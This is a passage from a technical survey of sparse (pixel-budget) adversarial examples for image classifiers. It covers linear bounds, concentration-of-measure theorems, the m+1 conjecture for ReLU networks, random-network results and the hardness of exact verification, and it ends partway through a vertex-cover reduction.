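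Pixels can also duplicate each other's effect. Suppose the margin is 4 − 3 max(p, q), which a ReLU network can compute because max(p, q) equals p + ReLU(q − p). In a black image, whitening either pixel or both lowers the margin from 4 to 1, its minimum. The top-k rule would add the two single-pixel drops of 3 to get 6, and so wrongly predict that changing both pixels flips the label.

For a network, adding up one-pixel drops measured at the original image may overstate or understate the effect of changing several pixels together. We can still get a bound by using each pixel's worst-case drop, the largest that changing it could cause in any valid image. Any change to k pixels can be made one pixel at a time, and each step lowers the margin by at most that pixel's worst-case drop. If the k largest worst-case drops add up to less than the margin, the image is safe at budget k.

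This bound can be very loose. In the "both" example, either pixel could flip the label if the other were already white, so the bound does not rule out a one-pixel attack on the black image. Verifiers use a related top-k bound. On its own, it certified none of the 61 CIFAR-10 images that Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen knew to be safe against one-pixel attacks.

An attack can use the ranking even if it is not a bound. CornerSearch, Croce and Hein's attack, first changes each pixel of a colour image, one at a time, to each of eight extreme colours, producing 8,192 trial images for a CIFAR-10 picture. It ranks these changes separately for each target label, then draws several at random, mostly from the top of the ranking, and applies them together. Croce and Hein preferred this to adding the best remaining pixel at each step, because a poor early choice can leave a step-by-step attack stuck.

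### The number of pixel sets

For a linear classifier with two labels, sorting replaces a search through all possible sets of pixels. Without such a shortcut, the search soon becomes enormous. An image of N pixels has N! / (k! (N − k)!) sets of k pixels. For an MNIST image, this comes to:

| Pixels changed | Possible sets |
|---|---|
| 1 | 784 |
| 2 | 306,936 |
| 3 | about 80 million |
| 5 | about 2.4 trillion |
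| 10 | about 2 × 10^22 |

Deng, He and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUSBRANCH*, use the five-pixel figure of 2.4 trillion sets to illustrate why exact verification is difficult. That figure counts only the positions of the changed pixels. With 256 shades of grey, each changed pixel can also take 255 new values. At a budget of one pixel, that makes 199,920 altered images, few enough for a computer to try them all and determine whether an adversarial example exists. At five pixels, each set of positions allows about a trillion combinations of shades.

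An attack can succeed more often at a larger budget, even though it has more sets of pixels to search, because more of those sets work. Suppose whitening one particular pair of pixels flips an MNIST image's label. At k = 2, only one set in 306,936 is that pair. At k = 20, about one set in 1,600 contains it, and at k = 100, about one in 62. An attack that picks sets at random is therefore much more likely to include the pair when its budget is large, although it must still leave the other pixels alone or change them without undoing the flip. The image has an adversarial example at all three budgets, so if the attack fails more often at the smaller ones, the only reason is that the search is less likely to find one.

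## Theorems about every classifier: most images, not all

The top-k rule works only for a linear classifier whose weights we know. Another group of theorems depends only on how much of the space of all possible images each decision region fills, so these theorems hold for every classifier. But they cover most images rather than all, and the meaning of "most" depends on how we sample the images.

### The volume argument

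An image with n coordinates, each between 0 and 1, is a point in an n-dimensional cube. The volume of a region is the probability that an image of pure static, with each coordinate drawn independently and uniformly at random, lands in it. The theorems rest on the fact that if a region S has a volume of at least one half, almost every point of the cube can be moved into S by changing at most a small multiple of √n coordinates.

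A special case illustrates this fact for black-and-white images. Let S be the set of 784-pixel images with at most 392 white pixels. The number of white pixels in a random image behaves like the number of heads in 784 coin tosses, so it averages 392. Its standard deviation is √784/2 = 14, which is small because most of the individual deviations cancel. About 98% of images therefore have at most 420 white pixels, and changing at most 28 pixels (√784) brings any of them into S.

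S may have a much stranger shape than this, but the general proof is short. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* contains its main steps:

1. For every image x, let f(x) be the smallest number of coordinate changes that takes x into S. Inside S, f is zero. Changing one coordinate of x changes f(x) by at most one.
2. McDiarmid's inequality covers any quantity of this kind, that is, one that depends on n independent random coordinates and never moves by more than one when a single coordinate changes. The probability that it falls short of its average by b or more is at most exp(−2b²/n). The same limit applies to exceeding the average by b or more.
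3. Let a be the average of f. On S, which fills at least half the cube, f falls short of its average by the full amount a. So 1/2 ≤ exp(−2a²/n), which means that a is at most √(n ln 2 / 2), or about 0.59√n.
4. By the other half of the inequality, the share of the cube that is a + b or more changes away from S is at most exp(−2b²/n).

A CIFAR-10 picture has n = 3,072 coordinates, so √n is about 55. The average distance to S is then at most 33 changes, and 99% of the cube lies within 117 changes of S. The mathematician Michel Talagrand gave a simpler formula, in which the share of the cube more than k changes from S is at most exp(−k²/n) divided by the volume of S. This bound is slightly weaker here, placing 99% of the cube within 128 changes.

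Since √n grows more slowly than n, the share of coordinates needed shrinks as pictures get larger. The 117 changes are 3.8% of the coordinates of a CIFAR-10 picture. For a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the same calculation gives 818 changes, or about 0.5%. The proof requires only that the coordinates be independent, so we can also treat a colour pixel's three values as a single coordinate. With N = 1,024 pixels, 99% of the cube then lies within 68 pixel changes of S.

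### A theorem for classes with a limited density

Shafahi and colleagues turn the volume argument into a theorem about sparse adversarial changes. They describe each class of images, such as cats, by a probability density over the cube, meaning the probability per unit of volume. The peak density U is the highest value of this density. It equals 1 if the images of the class are uniform static, and it is larger for any other class.

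Suppose a class has peak density U, and a classifier gives that class's label to at most half of the cube. Draw a random image from the class. Then, for every budget k, with probability at least

1 − 2U exp(−k²/n),

either the classifier already mislabels the image, or an adversary can make it do so by changing at most k coordinates while keeping the image valid.

The proof takes S to be everything outside the label's decision region. Since the region fills at most half of the cube, S fills at least half. By Talagrand's formula, the points farther than k changes from S have a volume of at most 2 exp(−k²/n). These are exactly the images that the classifier labels correctly and no change within the budget can move out of the region. The probability that a random image of the class is one of them is at most their volume times the highest density, U. Subtracting this product from 1 gives the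 theorem.

The shape of the decision region appears nowhere in the proof, which is why the theorem holds for every classifier. The guarantee depends heavily on U, however. For n = 3,072, the formula gives these budgets:

| Peak density U | Smallest budget with any guarantee | Budget for a 99% guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47 | 128 |
| 10^100 | 843 | 851 |
| 10^1000 | 2,661 | 2,663 |
| 10^1334 | none | none |

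With U = 1, the formula is negative, and so uninformative, for every budget below 47. With U = 10^1000, it guarantees nothing until the budget reaches about 2,660 changes, or 87% of all coordinates, and two more changes raise the guarantee to 99%. Once ln(2U) reaches n, the formula guarantees nothing even at k = n, when the adversary may replace the whole image.

In 3,072 dimensions, even modest concentration produces a density of 10^1000. If the images of a class are spread evenly over a box that confines each coordinate to a fraction q of its range, the density inside the box is (1/q)^n, where n is the number of dimensions. This gives about 10^1000 at q = 0.47. At q = 0.37, the theorem guarantees nothing.

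Part of the weakness comes from the formula. In an appendix, Shafahi and colleagues derive a sharper inequality, equivalent to the four-step argument above, which lowers the starting point for U = 10^1000 from 2,661 changes to 1,914. But no proof could lower it much further, because concentrated classes can be robust. One example is a class of dim pictures, in which every coordinate lies between 0 and 0.47. A classifier can count the coordinates above 0.47 and label a picture "dim" whenever the count is below 1,628. Its "dim" region then fills just under half of the cube. Every picture in the class starts with a count of zero, and each change raises the count by at most one, so every picture is safe against 1,627 changes.

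### Whether the theorem covers photographs

Nobody knows the peak density of a class of photographs, and Shafahi and colleagues consider the exact properties of real image distributions unknowable. A rough argument suggests that the density is far too high for the theorem to guarantee anything. The density of an image is a product of one factor per coordinate, each conditional on the coordinates before it. If the earlier coordinates narrow the next one down to a fraction q of its range, its factor is about 1/q. The theorem is therefore empty if q is typically 37% or less, and even the sharper inequality is empty if q is about 14% or less. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually narrow a pixel's brightness down much further than that.

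The density is also infinite if even one coordinate, such as a corner pixel that is always black, has the same value in every image of the class, because the class then has no volume. Shafahi and colleagues reply that one can add a little random noise to every pixel, which gives the class a positive volume, and then look for adversarial examples near the noisy images. This is reasonable for distances that measure the size of changes, but it doesn't help with a pixel budget. The noise changes every pixel, so the guarantee would apply to the noisy image instead of the original.

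High density is one of several escapes they list. A classifier could answer "don't know" on most of the cube and reserve its labels for small regions, although an adversary could still alter images to make it answer "don't know". The classifier could also compress each image to fewer dimensions before classifying it, which may help if it preserves accuracy and doesn't raise the density much. Finally, adversarial examples might exist but be too hard to compute.

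They also show that pictures with more pixels are not inherently easier to attack, contrary to a common belief. Suppose we enlarge MNIST by replacing each pixel with a b by b block of identical pixels. They prove that the enlarged problem is exactly as hard to make robust as the original if the permitted L2 (straight-line) distance grows by a factor of b. The peak density of the enlarged classes rises just enough to cancel the effect of the extra dimensions. For pixel budgets, repainting k pixels of the small picture corresponds to repainting b²k pixels of the large one, so the share of the picture an attacker must repaint need not fall as √n/n would suggest.

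One experiment compared MNIST digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels (3,136 coordinates) with CIFAR-10 pictures (3,072 coordinates). The CIFAR-10 network failed at far smaller L2 distances, whether or not its training included attacked images. The researchers attribute at least part of the gap to CIFAR-10's lower peak density, since its neighbouring pixels are less alike than those in the enlarged digits. That may be right, but the experiment tested particular networks under particular attacks. Even if CIFAR-10's peak density is lower than that of the enlarged digits, it could still be much too high for the sparse theorem to apply.

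### A theorem that needs no density

Dai and Gifford avoid the peak density by drawing the random image from the classifier's own decision region. Their images have a finite bit depth, meaning that each coordinate takes one of finitely many values, such as the 256 levels of an ordinary image file, so the possible images can be counted. A class is the set of all images to which the classifier gives one label. They call a class "interesting" if it is not empty and contains at most half of all possible images, because a larger class would consist largely of static. At most one label can have a class that large.

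In terms of the number of coordinates n, their theorem is:

For every c > 0, the share of an interesting class that is safe against changes to 2 + c√n coordinates is less than 2 exp(−2c²).

To leave less than 1% of the class safe, c must be about 1.63, or about 92 coordinate changes for a 32 by 32 colour picture. Dai and Gifford remark that the proof also works for whole pixels, which gives about 54 changed pixels out of 1,024. Neither figure depends on the number of brightness levels.

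The proof treats every possible image as a point in a network and links two images if they differ in one coordinate. Let C be an interesting class and C′ the set of its safe images. By definition, every image within the budget of C′ is also in C. A theorem by Harper implies that adding everything within 2 + c√n steps of a set multiplies its size by more than exp(2c²)/2, as long as the result fills at most half of the network. With c = 1.63, the factor is about 100. Since C contains the enlarged set, it is more than 100 times as large as C′.

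The bound in this theorem does not grow as a class gets smaller, unlike the one from Shafahi and colleagues. If a class is spread evenly over a decision region that fills one part in 10^100 of the cube, its peak density is 10^100, and the density formula requires 851 changes for a 99% guarantee, while Dai and Gifford's bound remains at 92.

However, the theorem applies mostly to images nobody would want to classify. It describes a random image from everything a network labels "cat", and photographs of cats are almost certainly a tiny share of those images. The classifier that checks whether most of 784 black-and-white pixels are black shows how much such a small share can differ from the rest. Suppose it labels ties "white", so that the "black" class is interesting. According to the theorem, fewer than 1% of the images it labels "black" are safe at 48 changes. Yet every image with at most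 100 white pixels is safe at 291 changes. Such images are extremely rare among those with a black majority, most of which are close to an even split.

### The brightness-sum classifier

A better proof could not replace √n with something that grows much more slowly, such as log n. Dai and Gifford show this with a classifier that adds up an image's coordinates and returns 0 if the sum is below n/2, and 1 otherwise. The images it labels 0 form an interesting class, and at least a fraction 1 − 4c of them are safe against changes to c√n − 2 coordinates.

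This is again because the sum over a random image typically differs from n/2 by an amount proportional to √n, and each change can move the sum by at most 1. An adversary therefore typically needs a number of changes proportional to √n to move the sum across the threshold.

For n = 3,072, their formula guarantees that at least half of the class is safe at 4 changes and at least 1% at 11, far below the upper bound of 92. Most of that gap arises because the formula is loose. If each coordinate can only be 0 or 1, the sum has a standard deviation of about 27.7, and by the normal approximation about 1% of the class is still safe at 71 changes. No theorem that covers this classifier could lower the 1% bound to fewer than 71 changes, so the bound of 92 is at most about 30% too high for images of this kind.

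### Applying the theorem to people

The theorem covers any rule that assigns labels to images, so Dai and Gifford apply it to human vision. They imagine a person in a room who sees a picture on a monitor and either chooses a label from a list or leaves the picture unlabelled. A memory stores every answer and returns it if the same picture comes up again, so each picture has only one answer. They also assume that the person would leave at least half of all possible pictures unlabelled, which is plausible because nearly all possible pictures look like static.

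The labelled pictures then form an interesting class. For colour pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, the whole-pixel version of the theorem implies that fewer than 1% of the labelled pictures would keep a label against an adversary who can change 367 well-chosen pixels, or 0.7% of the picture. Dai and Gifford connect this with line drawings, which convey a great deal with few pixels. They overlay the outline of a parachute on a photograph and on random static, and a viewer sees a parachute in both.

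The theorem concerns a random draw from everything a person would label, and most of those pictures presumably resemble static with just enough structure to suggest an object. It therefore doesn't show that changing 367 pixels can make a clear photograph of a dog unrecognisable. The argument is more convincing as a warning about the goal of robustness. Dai and Gifford themselves conclude that a vision system that matches human judgement has to change its answer after some small changes, because people do.

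### Why the constant classifier is no contradiction

Both theorems hold for every classifier, but they apply only to labels whose decision region fills at most half of the space. A constant classifier gives every input the same label, so it has no adversarial examples. This is consistent with the theorems because that label's region fills the whole space.

If a classifier never uses a label, that label's class is empty, so it is not "interesting" in the sense of Dai and Gifford's theorem. An unused label does meet the condition in the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues, because its region fills none of the cube. The conclusion is still true, because a classifier that never outputs "cat" mislabels every image of a cat, and the conclusion covers mislabelled images as well as those with adversarial examples.

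A label that covers more than half of the space can still be vulnerable if the classifier is not constant. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* proves that if no label covers more than 99% of the space, a budget proportional to √n is enough to change the label of 99% of random images. The four-step argument shows that if all labels except the most common one fill a share v of the cube, a random image is on average at most √(n ln(1/v) / 2) changes away from the nearest image with one of those labels. For n = 3,072 and v = 1%, the average is at most 84 changes, and 99% of random images are within 169.

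The bound grows slowly as v shrinks. Even a share of one part in 10^100 gives an average of at most 595 changes. The bound approaches the size of the picture only for extremely small shares, and it is infinite for the constant classifier, where v = 0. The detector for all-white images has an extremely small share. On black-and-white images of 784 pixels, its "white" region is a single image out of 2^784. The bound on the average distance is then 462 changes, and the true average is 392.

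The same formula works for targeted attacks if v is the share of the cube that receives the target label. If that label covers a thousandth of the cube, a random image with 3,072 coordinates needs on average at most 103 coordinate changes to reach it. A label the classifier never assigns has a share of zero, so the formula gives no finite bound for it. All these averages are over random images, so they don't bound the number of changes needed to turn a photograph of a ship into one labeled "cat".

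### Starting from a few errors

In the theorems so far, an altered image counts as adversarial if the classifier's label changes or differs from the label of the original image's class. Diochnos and colleagues use the error-region definition, under which the new label must be wrong for the altered image. They assume uniformly random black-and-white images and a classifier that already mislabels some share of them. The adversary then only has to move an image into the region where the classifier errs.

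If the initial error is 1%, changing about 1.17√n pixels is enough to raise it to 50%, and changing about 2.34√n is enough to raise it to 99%. For n = 784, that is about 33 and 66 pixels. These constants are for large n, and direct calculations for n between 1,000 and 100,000 match them. Diochnos and colleagues prove somewhat higher bounds of 1.52√n and 3.04√n that hold for every n. For n = 784, those are about 43 and 85 pixels.

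The constants come from the hardest case for the adversary, in which the error region is an L0 ball. Among all sets of a given size, an L0 ball gains the fewest new images when one adds every image within a given number of pixel changes. For 784 pixels, a ball around the all-black image that fills 1% of the space contains the images with up to about 359 white pixels. Allowing 33 changes extends it to 392 white pixels, which covers half of all images, and another 33 extend it to 425, which covers 99%.

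The result requires some initial error, because a classifier that is always right has no error region. But the amount matters little. Lowering it from 1% to one in a million raises the proven budget for reaching 50% from about 43 pixels to 74.

The assumption's meaning for photographs is less clear. The error rate here is for random black-and-white noise, and most noise has no true label to check the classifier's answer against. Diochnos and colleagues say that their results, like the others proved by then, do not cover the distributions that generate real images.

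*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, by the same three researchers, extends the result to every distribution in which the coordinates are independent, even if each coordinate has a different distribution. This allows for pictures that are usually dark at the edges and bright in the middle, but not for neighbouring pixels that tend to match, which is a more important feature of photographs. The argument also works without independence for any distribution that is "concentrated", meaning that most images lie close to every set that contains at least half of the probability. The paper leaves open whether photographs have this property.

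It also mentions that vulnerability on random vectors could carry over to realistic images if a smooth function turns the vectors into the images, because a small change to the vector then produces a small change to the image. This approach looks unpromising for a pixel budget, since a small change to the vector would normally alter many pixels slightly, and L0 distance counts each of them in full.

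The volume argument proves that a nearby image exists but gives no practical way to find it, so Shafahi and colleagues could list computational hardness as an escape. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) later largely ruled out that escape for images with independent coordinates. It gives attacks that run in polynomial time, meaning that their running time grows no faster than a fixed power of n, and work as long as the classifier's initial error is not vanishingly small.

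## Theorems about particular networks: how many pixels should suffice

The theorems that hold for every classifier give budgets that grow like √n, where n is the number of coordinates. If the classifier is a ReLU network, we can also use the fact that it is piecewise linear, meaning that its scores are linear functions of the pixels as long as no ReLU switches on or off. Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples*, argue that changing about m + 1 coordinates should be enough to reach any of a network's m labels, however large the picture is. For ten labels, that is 11 coordinates. For the 1,000 labels of ImageNet, it is 1,001 out of 150,528, which fit into 334 colour pixels.

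The argument lets pixels take any real value, and the researchers prove only some of its steps.

### Two changes among a million cells

Their first result concerns a simpler kind of classifier, defined by m hyperplanes. A hyperplane is a flat boundary on which a weighted sum of the coordinates, plus a constant, equals zero. Each image has a list of m signs, which record whether it lies on the positive or negative side of each hyperplane. Images with the same list form a cell, and the classifier may give each cell any label. Twenty hyperplanes can cut the space into 2^20 cells, just over a million.

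Each coordinate has a column of 20 weights, one for each hyperplane. Moving the coordinate changes the 20 sums in proportion to this column. Suppose some combination of k columns has the same signs as the target cell. If we move those k coordinates in proportion to the combination's coefficients, the changes eventually outweigh the sums' starting values, and the image enters the target cell. This step is a theorem that holds for every starting image, provided the coordinates can move as far as necessary.

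To estimate how large k must be, Shamir and colleagues assume that the weights have random signs. A single column then matches a given list of 20 signs with probability one in 2^20, so n must be about a million before one change is likely to be enough. If we combine two columns and vary their proportions, the list changes each time one of the 20 sums passes through zero, which produces 40 different lists. With 250 coordinates there are 31,125 pairs of columns, and 40 lists per pair make about 1.2 million, slightly more than the 2^20 possible lists. Two changes should therefore often be enough once n reaches about 250.

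Each pair produces exactly 40 lists, but the conclusion is only an estimate because different pairs can produce the same lists. In an experiment with random weights and n = 250, the pairs covered about 35% of the cells, compared with the 70% expected if they were independent. Coverage rose quickly towards 100% as n increased. So at n = 250, the theorem guarantees that only about a third of the cells are reachable by changing two coordinates, although two changes may reach some of the others from a favourable starting image.

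Other arrangements require changing every coordinate. In the researchers' example, one cell contains the images whose coordinates are all below 1, and another contains those whose coordinates are all above 2. They set such cases aside as atypical because defining these two cells takes 2n hyperplanes.

### Following a path with m + 1 coordinates

The argument for networks starts with an image x and any image y that already has the target label. It then proceeds as follows:

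1. Draw a straight line from x to y. Along this line, the network's m scores trace a path of straight segments from the scores of x to those of y.
2. Choose m coordinates of x and freeze the rest. As long as no ReLU switches, an m by m matrix describes how the m scores respond to the m free coordinates.
3. Invert the matrix to find the change in the free coordinates that moves the scores along the path.
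4. Continue until a ReLU switches or the path bends, then compute the new matrix and repeat.

If this procedure reaches the end of the path, the altered image has exactly the same scores as y, and so the same label, but differs from x in at most m coordinates. The procedure may have changed those coordinates thousands of times, but L0 distance counts each of them only once. Many small changes could still add up to a large L2 distance.

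For example, suppose that two pixels p and q contribute 2p + q to the score for A and p + q to the score for B. To lower A's score by 1 and raise B's by 1, we must lower p by 2 and raise q by 3. Inverting the matrix of coefficients gives this answer, but neither change is possible if pixels must stay between 0 and 1.

The procedure can also get stuck when a ReLU switches. Suppose a network has the single output q − |p − ½|, and only p may change while q stays at 0. Raising p from 0.2 raises the output until it reaches 0 at p = ½. Raising p further lowers the output, so a search for a higher output has to turn back, which Shamir and colleagues call a reflection. If q may change too, the search can cross p = ½ and keep increasing the output by raising q faster than p. The procedure uses m + 1 free coordinates instead of m because the extra one leaves a choice of directions that all produce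 the desired change in the scores, and some of these cross the boundary where the ReLU switches.

The search may also take infinitely many ever shorter steps and converge to a point partway along the path, which the researchers call a sinkhole. This failure is harder to exclude. Choosing directions at random can help to avoid sinkholes, but the researchers list proving that the search avoids them as an open problem. So m + 1 is a prediction supported by a good argument, and they call the general claim a conjecture.

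### Eleven pixels on MNIST

They tested the prediction on an MNIST network with one hidden layer of 256 units and an accuracy of 95.72%. They picked the 11 pixels whose brightness varies most across the training images and ran 1,000 randomised searches, stopping any that strayed from the path or exceeded 2,000 steps. Many searches failed, but the successful ones turned a 7 into every other digit by changing the same 11 pixels. For the 3, the altered image matched all ten target scores to two decimal places. The algorithm found no adversarial examples with 10 pixels.

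That closely matches m + 1 = 11, but the test is narrow. It covers one small network on an easy dataset, and the published results start from a 7 and include no success rate over the test set. The algorithm also does not limit pixel values.

The failure at 10 pixels also does not mean that the minimal budget is 11. The algorithm is designed to copy all ten scores, but a targeted attack succeeds whenever the target's score is the highest. Even copying the softmax probabilities requires matching only nine score differences, because adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

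### Where the argument breaks

Limiting the range of pixel values can greatly increase the number of pixels an adversary must change. The output of the ReLU network that detects all-white MNIST images depends only on the sum of the pixels. An adversary who starts from the all-black image must change all 784 pixels if their values have to stay in the valid range, but only one if a pixel may take the value 784.

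Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, raise the same objection with a linear classifier. The input coordinates lie between −1 and 1, the weights are at most 1/√n in magnitude, and the image's score is at least 1. To flip the label by changing one coordinate, an adversary must move it by at least √n, which is 28 for n = 784, but the allowed range is only 2 wide. Each valid change lowers the score by at most 2/√n, so reducing the score to zero takes at least √n/2 changes, or 14 for n = 784. This number grows with the size of the image, whereas m + 1 does not.

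Shamir and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not apply directly to images, and they leave open how many more coordinates an adversary would need to change to keep each value within bounds. They also claim that adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training set, should not affect whether adversarial examples exist. Even if this is true when values are unlimited, such training could still remove every adversarial example that keeps values within bounds and lies within a small pixel budget of some image.

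The inversion step fails if the network ignores one of the chosen pixels, because that pixel's column in the matrix is then all zeros and the matrix has no inverse. The researchers reply that a random matrix of real numbers has an inverse with probability one. But a ReLU outputs exactly zero for a whole range of inputs, so the matrices of an actual network are not random in this sense. If fewer than m units in the last hidden layer are active, no choice of pixels gives an invertible matrix. For the classifier with scores h, −h and −0.1, the matrix is never invertible, because the scores depend only on h.

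The first step needs an image that already has the target label. Some classifiers never output that label, such as a constant classifier when the target is any other label. The argument therefore applies only to labels that the classifier assigns to some input.

Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) show in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* that this restriction matters for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. If all the weights leading into one output are positive, that output can never fall below its bias, so no input can produce certain combinations of scores. Such networks occupy a positive volume in the space of possible weights, so their probability is not zero. They are still very rare among networks with random weights. With 256 hidden units and random signs, the chance that all the weights into a given output are positive is one in 2^256.

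Jiang and Haghtalab also prove that a block common in transformers can produce every output. The block adds its input to a function of a normalised copy of that input. Because the function's values stay bounded, the sum can take any value if the input can be arbitrarily large. Valid pictures have bounded pixel values, so the proof doesn't show which outputs they can produce. It also puts no limit on the number of coordinates that must change.

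The m + 1 prediction can fail even when pixel values are unlimited, the maps are invertible and the target is reachable. Consider a network that starts from one half, subtracts |x − 1| for each of 784 pixels x, and labels the image "white" if the result is positive. ReLUs can compute this, since |x − 1| equals ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(1 − x). The network has one output, so the prediction is that changing two pixels should suffice. The white image has the target label, and on every linear piece each pixel changes the output at a rate of +1 or −1, so each map has an inverse. But the all-black image has an output of −783.5, and changing one pixel to any real value raises the output by at most 1, so flipping the label requires changing all 784 pixels. The m + 1 prediction, if it is right, can therefore hold only for typical networks.

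### The nearest other label in a random network

One way to make "typical" precise is to draw the weights at random. De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018), in *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*, study very wide networks whose weights come from a bell curve. The inputs are black-and-white images of n pixels, and the sign of a single output determines the label. For large n and ReLU networks, the average minimal budget is at least

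√(n / (2π ln n)).

This gives about 4.3 flips for n = 784 and 7.8 for n = 3,072. The budget rises with the size of the picture but falls as a share of the pixels.

A rough derivation explains the formula. If the output is scaled to have a standard deviation of 1, flipping one pixel changes it by a random amount with a standard deviation of about 2/√n, or 0.071 for n = 784. An adversary can choose the best of n pixels, and the largest of n independent draws from a bell curve is about √(2 ln n) standard deviations, here 3.65. The best flip therefore lowers the output by about 0.26. If later flips are equally effective, bringing a typical output of 1 down to zero takes about 3.8 flips. For general n, the estimate is √(n / (8 ln n)), which is the theorem's formula with 8 in place of 2π.

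The proof instead counts the images with the other label at each distance. As the number of flips h grows, there are more images at that distance, and each is more likely to have the other label. The average count changes from almost zero to an enormous number when h passes

(z/2) √(n / ln n),

where z is the size of the original output in standard deviations. For n = 784, this threshold is 5.4 flips if z = 1 and 10.8 if z = 2. Averaging over z produces the formula for the average budget.

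An average count close to zero proves that images with the other label are very unlikely to exist nearer than the threshold. An enormous average does not prove that most networks have such an image just beyond it, because a few networks could account for the average. The experiments are therefore important for that half of the claim. De Palma and colleagues generated 1,000 random networks at each of several sizes and searched by repeatedly flipping the most damaging pixel. The distances they found followed the formula, with a leading constant of 0.405 compared with the predicted 0.399.

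For small inputs they could also try every possible set of flips. Adding up their results gives the share of random images with an adversarial example at each budget:

| Pixels | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45.4% | 73.4% | 88.0% | 94.7% |
| 100 | 38.3% | 65.4% | 81.3% | 91.1% |
| 150 | 29.1% | 55.4% | 73.3% | 85.3% |

Because the search was exhaustive, the lower shares at smaller budgets come entirely from images for which no adversarial example exists.

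The choice of pixels matters a great deal. Flipping pixels in random order instead changes the label after about n/3 flips on average, which would be about 260 for an MNIST-sized image.

De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks*, extend the analysis to real-valued inputs and convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at many positions in the picture. They prove that the L1 distance (the sum of the sizes of all changes) to the nearest differently labelled input is probably at least of order √n, up to logarithmic factors. If every coordinate stays between 0 and 1, changing k coordinates gives an L1 distance of at most k, so an image that is safe within an L1 distance of r is also safe at any budget below r coordinates.

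The constants are too weak for this to help with ordinary pictures. For random pixel values and n = 3,072, the formula guarantees at best an L1 distance of 0.12 with probability one half, which is less than one full change from black to white. The guaranteed distance would reach 1 only with about 800,000 coordinates. The researchers acknowledge that their constants are not sharp.

Other theorems about random networks use L2 distance. Daniely and Schacham proved that if each layer is much narrower than the one before, most inputs have an adversarial example at an L2 distance of about the input's length divided by √n, up to logarithmic factors. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) extends this work to convolutional networks. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) reduces the distance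 to Daniely and Schacham's and shows that a single gradient step finds the adversarial example, if the depth is constant and the layers do not widen too quickly. A gradient step may change every pixel slightly, so these theorems neither confirm nor refute the m + 1 prediction.

### What training changes

The results for random networks need not hold for trained networks. De Palma and colleagues point out that if a network is trained to return the last bit of its input, flipping that bit always changes the label.

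For ordinary tasks, the effect of training seems to depend on the data. In their 2020 experiments with L1 distance, De Palma and colleagues found that training on MNIST left the typical distance for digits close to that of a random network, while training on CIFAR-10 cut it to roughly a third. They suggest that digits on a uniform black background are easier to keep away from the decision boundary than photographs with varied backgrounds. Overfitting may also have contributed, since the CIFAR-10 networks were 16.3 percentage points less accurate on test images than on training images.

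Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, offer a more general explanation. Natural images lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space of all images. They propose that training first pulls the decision boundary close to this surface, then makes shallow dents in the boundary so that each training image is on the correct side. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, the average L2 distance from test images to the boundary fell quickly in the first few passes through the training data and then fluctuated. A change with a small L2 distance can alter thousands of pixels, so this result does not show that a small pixel budget is enough.

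In the 2018 experiments, which counted pixel flips, De Palma and colleagues converted MNIST digits to black and white and trained 400 networks to tell odd digits from even ones, with an average test accuracy of 98.8%. For random noise, the average number of flips needed to change the classification remained close to the predicted 4.3. In a related experiment with 20 networks, correctly classified test digits needed 10.47 flips on average and misclassified ones only 2.30. The search flipped the most damaging pixel at each step, so the true averages may be somewhat lower.

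Shi and colleagues found the opposite pattern in their exact measurements, where the average minimal budget was smaller for test digits than for all possible images. For their 256-pixel images, the random-network formula gives 2.7 flips, which is below the true average over all images for both of their trained networks.

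## Exact answers for single images: verification and its cost

The theorems about random networks describe typical cases, so they don't establish whether a particular image is safe in a particular trained network. That is a yes-or-no question: given a classifier, an image x and a budget k, does any valid image within k pixel changes of x get a different label?

Checking several budgets for an adversarial example of image x also gives the minimal budget m(x) at which one exists. For a 784-pixel image, a binary search needs at most ten checks.

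### How hard the question is

For black-and-white images and two labels, Barceló and colleagues worked out how the difficulty depends on the type of classifier. They asked whether some method can always answer in polynomial time.

For perceptrons, which are linear classifiers with two labels, such a method exists, because the top-k rule only has to sort the pixels.

A method also exists for free binary decision diagrams. A binary decision diagram is a flow chart in which each box tests one pixel and has two exits, one for black and one for white, and each endpoint gives a label. The diagram is free if no route tests the same pixel twice. Decision trees are a special case.

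To find m(x) in such a diagram, we can work backwards from the endpoints, assigning a number to each endpoint and box. An endpoint with a new label gets 0, and an endpoint with the current label gets infinity. For each box, we take the number at the end of each exit, add 1 if that exit doesn't match the pixel's colour in x, and keep the smaller of the two totals. The starting box's number is m(x).

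Suppose the diagram tests pixel 1, then pixel 2 if pixel 1 is black or pixel 3 if it is white, and returns A if the last pixel tested is white and B if it is black. An image x with three black pixels is labeled B. From the box for pixel 2 or pixel 3, reaching A takes one change. Keeping pixel 1 black therefore takes one change in total and turning it white takes two, so m(x) = 1. The method requires a free diagram, in which no route tests the same pixel twice. Otherwise the route with the fewest changes might treat a pixel as black in one box and white in another, so no image could follow it.

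For multilayer perceptrons, which are ReLU networks with at least one layer between the pixels and the output, deciding whether an image has an adversarial example within a given pixel budget is NP-complete. NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every yes has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. Here the proof is an adversarial example, which a computer checks by counting the changed pixels and running the network. "Complete" means that the question is at least as hard as every other question in NP, so a polynomial-time method for it would give one for all of them. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

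A standard way to prove hardness is to encode a known hard problem in a network. One such problem is vertex cover, which is NP-complete. It can be pictured as finding the smallest number of guards for a building such that every corridor has a guard in at least one of the two rooms it joins. Each room is represented by a pixel, which is white (1) if the room has a guard and black (0) if it doesn't. For each corridor, between rooms p and q, the network computes ReLU(1 − p − q), which is 1 if both pixels are black and 0 if either is white. The network adds these terms and returns "unguarded" if the sum is above one half.

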